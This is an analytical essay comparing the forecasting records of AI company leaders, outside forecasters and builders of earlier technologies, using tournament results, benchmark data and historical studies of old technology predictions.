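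Schrittwieser publicly predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Anthropic reports that, months before then, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, though it succeeded only about half the time. Such progress is usually measured this way, but an employer would not call that success rate reliable.

OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" for 2026 seems, if anything, too cautious, judging by the 722 mathematical manuscripts the company published in October.

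Larger claims about mathematics have done worse. In early 2025 Google DeepMind claimed to be close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. It apparently has not announced a solution since, but the claim is hard to score because "close" doesn't set a deadline. Aidan McLau, who later worked at OpenAI, made a prediction that is much easier to score. He gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.6², or 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50%.

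One of the seven problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of OpenAI's claim in September 2026. If that claim amounts to a solution, official recognition will still take years, because the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution by OpenAI would not make DeepMind's claim correct, but it would make the general expectation behind it look far more reasonable.

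OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is the best example of a company judging its own prediction. Altman announced the goal in October 2025 and admitted that OpenAI might totally fail to reach it. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, based on its own measurements, that it had a system that could work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because human interns need help too, but Altman's announcement hadn't specified how much help was acceptable.

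### Forecasts about the companies themselves

Developers sometimes underestimate their own companies' growth. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the past three years, reaching $9–10 billion, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Clubic reported in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter, while Anthropic had planned its computing capacity for tenfold growth.

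Growing 80-fold a year means tripling in three months, because 80^(1/4) is about 3. At the planned rate, revenue would have increased by only 78% in that time. By the end of July, annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Reuters, compared with roughly $36 billion if it had grown as planned. The company made this expensive mistake about its own revenue, on which it had information that no outsider had. Because the mistake was an underestimate, it doesn't fit the theory that developers exaggerate everything. At least one outside forecaster had made a similar mistake about 2025, admitting in Planned Obsolescence to having been much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue.

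OpenAI, by contrast, was too optimistic about its user growth. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that the company aimed to have a billion users by the end of 2025, but ChatGPT only neared a billion weekly users about seven months after that deadline.

Companies have some power to make these predictions about their own activities come true, so a correct one is evidence of competence at carrying out a plan as much as of foresight. OpenAI can lower its prices to attract users, and Anthropic can tell its engineers to use Claude for everything. Redwood Research suggests that employees were already using AI as much as possible to learn about it and test it, which would raise the share of code it writes.

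Anthropic can't decide the American unemployment rate, but a warning about unemployment can help prevent it. Amodei told Axios that he was speaking out to get governments and other companies to prepare. If they respond by protecting entry-level jobs, his forecast could prove wrong because they acted on it.

### Sixty years of predictions

AI researchers' predictions were already proving too optimistic long before anyone could buy shares in an AI company. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1970, Life magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. By 1985, no machine had come close to either description.

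These researchers sometimes predicted the right event but the wrong date. In the late 1950s, Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about three decades later than they had predicted.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that more than a third named a date 15 to 25 years away. People made predictions like this in very different decades, which suggests that many of them chose a period short enough to be exciting but long enough to be safe.

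Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her, but sceptics still cite the result. The 18-year gap AI Impacts found between the predictions of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers comes from the same collection. The gap doesn't show that either group was more accurate, though, and the study is not good evidence for or against experts' accuracy.

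Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists is more informative because it covered both a capability and its impact. In 2016, while working part-time at Google, he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would "do better than radiologists" within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI became very good at finding some diseases in scans. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, according to Deena Mousa in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, so a system can beat them at reading scans without replacing them.

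### Which predictions get scored

*2025 in AI predictions* assesses 12 forecasts about 2025, by developers and others. Ten were false or mostly false, and nine of those overestimated AI. One was partly correct. The only fully correct forecast came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks from a list of difficult ones.

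This is not a success rate for developers, partly because many of the forecasters were not developers. By its own account, the collection is also a convenience sample, and people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI. A journalist looking for failures would find Musk's robotaxi predictions long before Schrittwieser's prediction about the eight-hour day, while a company writing its own history would probably find Schrittwieser's first.

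Careless scoring also introduces errors. Inhumain's anonymous *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks Altman's statement that AGI *could* arrive by 2025 as "wrong". It also lists him as predicting AGI in "a few thousand days", but his essay said that *superintelligence* was possible in that time and might take longer.

A better record would include every forecast that a developer makes, with the test fixed in advance. The State of AI Report, a yearly review by investors, comes close. It makes roughly ten predictions a year and publishes a verdict on each. Of 69 predictions, it rated 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. These verdicts are also self-graded, but readers can inspect the reasons for each one. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked the project's own scenario, which Kokotajlo worked on, and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the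 predicted pace. None of the frontier companies appears to publish a comparable record of its leaders' forecasts.

### Capability and impact

Developers' errors seem to differ between capability and impact. Their recent forecasts of narrow capabilities, such as the length of programming tasks, have either been right or come true months late. Forecasts of general human-level AI have been much less accurate, with errors of decades, and Musk's have already failed once this decade. So whether a prediction concerns one measurable skill or intelligence in general matters as much as who makes it.

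Forecasts of impact have the weakest record of the three, but also the shortest. Hinton was wrong about the demand for radiologists, and Musk was years too early about driverless taxis. Musk's forecast depended on both a capability and its use on public roads. The unemployment forecast cannot be judged yet. These cases are too few to show how often developers are wrong about the economy, especially since both failures involved work in which mistakes can kill people and regulators are unusually cautious.

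Software is a fairer test because it has few such obstacles. Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code, though he missed the date by less than about a year. He also told Patel that demand for software engineers would eventually fall by 90%, but he didn't say by what year, so his judgement of capability and his judgement of impact can't be compared in the industry he knows best.

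## How accurate have outside forecasters been about AI?

AI leaders have tended to expect human-level AI too early. Outside forecasters, by contrast, have mostly underestimated how soon AI would pass difficult tests, many of them by years. Few of their forecasts about AI's effects on society can be checked yet, and the errors so far include both overestimates and underestimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

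From June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on related subjects. The institute rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, to test whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

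Four of the results concerned AI. Three were scores on benchmark tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to each result.

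| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the Olympiad result surprised them most. The experts did better on all four questions, giving each outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters. These advantages would multiply to a factor of about 65 if the outcomes were independent, but all four depended on the same general improvement in language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to be wrong on all four questions, so the combined evidence for the experts is much weaker than a factor of 65.

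The tournament mostly compared one group of outsiders with another, so its results are also not evidence that developers forecast better than outsiders. The experts were not mainly AI lab staff. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes them as experts in various domains relevant to existential risk.

### Hydrogen and carbon capture

The experts in the same tournament did worse on two questions, one about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the other about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

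| Outcome in 2024 | Domain experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes | 600,000 | 320,000 | 10,000 |

Both groups were too optimistic about these technologies, but the experts were further off. The experts expected 60 times as much carbon capture as there was, while the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

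In both fields, the domain experts expected more of the technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for energy. The AI results alone could mean that experts understood the technology better. The energy results suggest instead that experts tend to be optimistic about their own field, and that optimistic forecasts happened to be more accurate for AI. Selection could produce this pattern in both fields if optimists about a technology are more likely to work on it.

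Two energy questions can't establish that rule, and they also measured something different from the AI questions. A benchmark score measures what an AI system can do in a test, while the price of hydrogen and the amount of carbon captured depend on companies building equipment and running it cheaply. Perhaps experts are better at predicting what a technology will be able to do than how quickly it will spread. The claim that AI's impact will exceed electricity's depends on both, so the experts' success with benchmarks supports only the part about capability.

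### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

Across the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

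Individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no knowledge of the subject, one predicting that nothing will change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions favoured these rules, because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change gives an excellent record on a rare event, such as nuclear war, until the event happens.

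The participants' median forecast was about 1 standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. This is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one person's forecast, even a famous person's, and to compare both with a trend line before trusting either.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe, but it found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and the risks they expected by 2100. The comparison covered catastrophes rather than economic growth, but it gives reason not to assume that forecasters who were right about a 2025 benchmark will also be right about AI's long-term impact.

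### LEAP's early results

LEAP began only in 2025, so most of its forecasts can't be checked yet. But on several benchmarks, AI has already reached or approached levels that panelists expected much later.

Murphy and colleagues asked about FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student several days each. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more on Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the test. The best FrontierMath score was 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

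This doesn't strictly resolve the forecast, because Tier 4 is a separate set of problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the test, also corrected errors in 42% of all its problems, so the current version differs from the one the experts had in mind. But a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems is unlikely to fail a quarter of the easier ones, so the experts' median forecast was almost certainly too low. The public's was even lower.

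The forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, proved too low even sooner. The median expert surveyed in late 2025 predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

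A reader's comment on that report makes the miss look less dramatic. The score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Luck also matters with so few problems, since a model able to solve 20% of them would get five or more right about one time in six. The experts' forecasts were too low, but 15 problems are too few to show that AI had made five years of progress in a month.

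LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In April 2026 the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

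The UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, it would reach about 11 hours by the end of 2026, more than three times the expert forecast. METR may be unable to confirm this extrapolation. In May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure models whose 50% horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, exceeded 16 hours.

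ForecastBench is a regularly updated set of forecasting questions that both people and AI systems answer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters expected AI to beat them on it in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how people interpret such results. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the best AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on this test.

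*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in which AI systems drew level with professional forecasters but did not beat them. Ten professionals from Metaculus outscored the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. If AI pulls ahead before 2028, all three groups will have predicted it too late, with superforecasters the closest.

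None of this shows whether industry staff on the LEAP panel forecast better than its economists or policy researchers. The institute plans to identify its most accurate panelists but does not appear to have published accuracy scores for each group of experts. Comparing those scores would be the most direct test yet of whether working in the industry improves forecasts.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

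Not every outsider underestimated the benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter about AI, made forecasts for 2025. About half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, and a few may have worked at frontier companies, but they were not a sample of developers.

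| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
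| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters' benchmark predictions were nearly right twice, too low twice and too high once. Their worst benchmark error was on Cybench, where some had guessed from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in scores.

Their one overestimate may be partly due to flaws in the test. Models often failed 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI later audited those 138 and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that had not memorised the expected answers would have struggled to score much above 84%, however good it was.

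People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year ahead about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about what the scores imply, which is one reason Kokotajlo and Erdil can disagree by a decade about the consequences of the same progress.

### Dates for AGI that moved

Changes in long-range forecasts are a weaker test of accuracy because they compare forecasts with later forecasts rather than with what happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in a paper published in 2018, to 2047 in Grace's 2023 survey. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the researchers were learning from real progress or following the old habit of predicting AGI in 15 to 25 years.

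These researchers moved their date 14 years earlier, and the remaining wait fell from 43 years to 24. A group that always said "25 years" would have moved its date one year later with each year that passed, so the size of the change suggests that the researchers learned something. Judged by their later view, their earlier date was much too late.

Metaculus gives sceptics stronger evidence. Around the end of 2024, its users' median date for the first general AI system was about 2031. By July 2026 it was October 2032, according to the site's list of questions on AGI. The event was roughly six years away both times, as it would be if forecasters habitually put it the same number of years ahead. On this evidence, the 2031 date was too early, even though for part of that period AI improved on benchmarks faster than LEAP's experts expected.

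These facts are compatible because Metaculus's definition of general AI requires more than high test scores. The system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay its arrival even if AI solves every problem in FrontierMath. Nobody can score the forecast yet. If such a system appears in 2031, the users who moved their dates later will have made their forecasts worse.

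### Few answers about impact

The clearest resolved forecasts about the use of AI concern revenue, which cautious forecasters underestimated. Even the unusually bullish people in the 2025 survey expected only about half the revenue that the three companies reached. Part of the error arose because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even if revenue had tripled from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, which was the top of the growth range many of them expected, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

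Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI but doesn't measure how much they gain from it. Broader measures have changed more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. Unemployment has also hardly changed, although Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

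These figures are evidence against the view that AI would have transformed the labour market by now. They don't show that the experts' forecasts were accurate, because most of those forecasts are for 2030 or later. One of them will also be hard to interpret because the survey gave experts a low estimate of current use. It told them that generative AI assisted with 2% of American working hours, and the median LEAP expert expected 18% in 2030. Murphy and colleagues later used a better estimate of the current figure, 4.1%. An expert who expected ninefold growth would have answered 37% from that starting point, so the forecast could turn out too low because of the survey's mistake rather than the expert's judgement.

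Some forecasts about AI adoption can be checked sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one superforecaster expects AI's capabilities to grow faster than people put them to use. He expects self-driving cars to become very common eventually, but thinks city-by-city regulation will keep their share of ride-hailing trips below 7% in 2027. A higher share would be evidence that outsiders underestimate AI's adoption as well as its capabilities.

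The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, to which experts gave 9% and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given nine times as much probability to the right answer as the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only about 1.09 times as much as the experts. Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services.

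## Did the builders of earlier technologies foresee their impact?

It is too early to check most forecasts of AI's impact, but many predictions about earlier technologies can now be checked. If the people who built those technologies usually judged their importance correctly, that would be a good reason to believe AI developers now. The ideal evidence would be the share of builders who were right among all those who said their invention would matter as much as electricity. Nobody seems to have calculated this base rate. The available evidence is a set of famous anecdotes and a few collections of old forecasts, most of them about smaller questions.

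### Famous mistakes in both directions

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In the same speech he predicted an end to famine and much longer lives, predictions similar to those in Amodei's essay. Strauss's son later said his father had meant nuclear fusion, which the government was researching in secret, and not the fission used in today's reactors. A historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. Strauss was wrong about the price in either case, because people still pay for the roughly one tenth of the world's electricity that fission supplies, and fusion supplies none.

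Strauss was a former banker who ran a government agency. Some people who worked with reactors expected much less of nuclear power. C. Guy Suits, research director of General Electric, which operated reactors for the government, had said a few years earlier that it would be expensive.

In 2021, Mark Zuckerberg's company was building the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. When he renamed the company from Facebook to Meta that October, he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade. The division building it lost about $58 billion from 2021 to 2024, and the company has since made AI its priority. The decade doesn't end until 2031, but few people use the virtual worlds so far. Zuckerberg was presumably sincere, since he renamed the company and accepted those losses.

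Wilbur Wright underestimated how soon people would be able to fly. He recalled in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The two of them flew in 1903, and Wilbur said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. The brothers also misjudged the impact of flight. Orville wrote in 1917, during the First World War, that they had expected the aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible.

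Robert Metcalfe co-invented Ethernet, a standard way of connecting computers. In a December 1995 column, he predicted that the internet would suffer a catastrophic collapse in 1996. It didn't, and in 1997 he put the column in a blender and ate it in front of a conference audience.

In the 1870s, well-qualified engineers disagreed about the prospects for electricity. William Siemens, whose company made dynamos and cables, proposed in 1877 to send the power of Niagara Falls to distant towns through copper wire. Two years later William Preece, a senior engineer at the British Post Office, dismissed the idea of dividing a current among many small lamps as an *ignis fatuus*, a false hope. Edison was demonstrating such a system by the end of that year.

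Gordon Moore is probably the best example of a builder who foresaw both the technology and its uses. In 1965, when he ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He expected this to lead to home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment. He later revised his forecast to a doubling every two years, but all three products arrived.

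People retell these stories because they are funny or impressive, so counting them would not show how often builders predicted correctly. Estimating that base rate requires forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

### Collections of old forecasts

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. O'Reilly's textbook chapter, *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, gives Wise's results for 18 areas of technology. The median area had 45% of its forecasts right, with a range from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than changes in the technology itself, which is the most direct historical evidence that impact is harder to forecast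 than capability.

Forecasts from 1967 had a similar success rate. The futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate them from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. These included the widespread use of computers in business, but not human hibernation or the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

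Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, estimates that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90–95% of the list to come true. He bases this on their statement that they would agree with about that share of the estimates, and on their separate list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would still have accepted roughly even bets. If they put 92.5% on each of the 100 items and 45% came true, their average Brier score would be about 0.47, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

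Their record was much better in one field, computers and communication, where about 80% of the forecasts were right. Albright attributes this to steady trends that anyone could see in 1967, such as falling costs. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies, though they could not explain why. In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) judged forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020 to be quite accurate. AI developers who forecast capabilities by extending a trend are therefore working in one of the more predictable fields.

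Fye and colleagues checked about 300 technology forecasts. They found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical data were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to name a date that was too late as one that was too early, which is evidence against the idea that promised technologies always arrive late. In a follow-up, Carie Mullins, a member of the team, collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and checked 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

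Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, looked only at forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and included subjects other than technology. She took 769 forecasts from 16 documents, published between the 1960s and 2000, and managed to check 435. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the predicted time, so a 1990 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% succeeded overall.

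| Forecasts | Checked | Right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About technology | 128 | 47 | 37% |
| About the economy | 91 | 17 | 19% |
| Based on numerical trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Based on expert judgement | 61 | 10 | 16% |

Nearly all of the expert-judgement forecasts in the table came from a single study, which the RAND Corporation published in 1964. The table therefore doesn't show how much of their low score is due to expert judgement in general and how much to that study, so the score is uncertain evidence against AI developers' predictions.

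The gap in accuracy between forecasts about technology and forecasts about the economy is more interesting, because it resembles the gap between capability and impact. The economy seems to be harder to predict, even after accounting for the methods people used, which Mullins suggests might explain the gap. Of the economic forecasts, 53% came from imagined scenarios, 37% from models and 10% from numerical trends. Overall, scenarios succeeded 30% of the time and models 38%. At those rates, this mixture of methods should have produced about 35% correct forecasts, nearly twice the actual share.

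Mullins also found that forecasts more than 20 years ahead did as well as 10-year forecasts. Her scoring rule probably explains much of this, because it allows a window of 6 years for a 10-year forecast and 18 years for a 30-year forecast.

Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warns against drawing major conclusions from it. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why he thinks we can learn very little from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score, such as the 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and had little incentive to be accurate. There is also usually no baseline for comparison, so a 45% success rate could mean brilliant guesses about hard questions or poor guesses about easy ones. Mullins reports that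 every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser was not convinced by how she calculated that baseline.

None of these success rates is the base rate for the leaders' claim, because they include correct predictions about technologies that had much less impact than electricity. For example, one of Kahn and Wiener's best predictions was direct satellite broadcasting to homes.

### Were insiders more accurate?

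Wise found that the accuracy of predictions was at best weakly related to the forecaster's general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. *Delphi Critique* reached a similar conclusion about the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. In most cases, experts' answers were indistinguishable from laypeople's.

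*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) comes closest to comparing insiders with outsiders. It uses a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, in which participants rated their own knowledge of each topic. The more people said they knew, the more optimistic they were, and top experts who worked in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the technology and to a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product that people adopt. But the Austrian survey was only four years old when the paper was published, so "optimistic" must largely mean more optimistic than other experts, who could have been too pessimistic.

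Energy provides a case in which experts were too gloomy. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, took expert forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost and compared them with actual costs in 2019. They made rival forecasts with four simple statistical models. Some of the models used Moore's law, here the rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year. Others used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. (That Wright was an aircraft engineer unrelated to the brothers.)

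Costs fell faster than almost anyone had forecast. According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by one of the research institutes involved, the middle forecasts from both experts and models were too high for five of the six technologies. The models' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their 90% ranges were much more likely to contain the true cost. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) likewise found, more broadly, that experts are often seriously overconfident about future costs and performance. However, six technologies in related industries are a small sample, and the same policies pushed down the cost of several of them.

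The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz a social explanation for why experts underestimated progress in renewable energy. An expert who predicts that a technology's cost will fall 80% within ten years risks being laughed at, even though this has already happened with solar power. AI leaders face the opposite incentive. Quartz also noted that people had adopted renewable energy more slowly than its falling cost would suggest. Politics and established companies slowed its use. Experts have also expected too much of some technologies, such as hydrogen and carbon capture.

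Some evidence suggests that insiders predict better than outsiders. The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and found that most did very badly, while people who worked in the industry, such as Bill Gates, did much better. But Gates is famous partly because he was right about computers, and fewer people review the predictions of executives who were wrong about them in 1980. People without industry experience can also predict well. About 80% of the dozens of predictions in the novelist H. G. Wells's 1901 book *Anticipations* were at least partly right, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*.

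A more promising approach is to ask insiders about the technology itself and have someone else make the forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues, who asked engineers only how complex a technology's parts were and how much each had to be customised. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for past technologies of that kind. When they tested the method on wind power and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83–100%. For AI, developers would describe the system and economists would estimate its effect on growth.

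### The certainty trough

Most of these collections treat experts as one group, but a technology's builders and its promoters can have very different opinions of it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described one such pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of the guidance systems in nuclear missiles. He distinguished people by how close they were to the work:

- **Builders** designed the guidance systems. They knew, for example, that test flights followed different routes from the ones missiles would take in a war, and they were fairly uncertain about accuracy.
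- **Committed users** ran the missile programmes or relied on them. They had accepted the official figures without seeing how the engineers arrived at them, and they were the most certain.
- **Outsiders and rivals**, such as supporters of bomber aircraft, were the most doubtful.

People who work directly on a technology are fairly uncertain about it, its committed users are less uncertain, and uncertainty rises again among people further from the work. MacKenzie called the dip among committed users the certainty trough. Strauss, the administrator, promised cheap power while Suits, the research director, warned about its cost, which fits the pattern well.

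Whether AI leaders are builders or committed users depends on the question. Amodei and Hassabis were researchers before they ran companies, and they remain close to the people who train and test the models, so on capability they resemble builders. But knowledge about productivity comes mostly from economists, and the leaders only use it. On economic impact, this puts them in MacKenzie's certainty trough, where people are committed to a technology but some distance from the evidence, and we would expect them to be more confident than their own staff. The surveys fit this loosely, because industry staff on the LEAP panel gave much the same forecasts as other experts. But selection would produce the same result if people who expect large effects are more likely to found AI companies.

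The trough is also only a sketch, which MacKenzie drew from interviews without measuring anyone's uncertainty. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen later studied climate modellers and argued that some were too attached to their models to see the flaws, and that scientists outside the modelling groups sometimes saw them better. AI developers may be similarly attached to their systems.

### Promises that help themselves come true

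Since the 1990s, sociologists including Harro van Lente and Nik Brown have studied how promises affect new technologies, an approach they call the sociology of expectations. In their account, a promise attracts money and talented people. If enough people believe it, it becomes a target that companies and governments pursue because they fear falling behind. Their extra work makes the promised result more likely.

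Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that came true partly because of the forecaster's insight and partly because an industry agreed to use it as a timetable. Once chip makers and their suppliers expected the number of components on a chip to keep doubling, each planned its next product on the assumption that the others would keep up, and for decades they did.

AI leaders' promises plausibly work the same way. Investors who believe them pay for data centres, and larger data centres allow better models. A promise can therefore be mild evidence of future progress, even if the speaker knows nothing the listener doesn't, because other people will act on it.

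Some steps between a technology's capability and its impact are much easier to achieve with money than others. Meta could pay engineers to improve its headsets, but no amount of spending could make a billion people want to spend their evenings in one.

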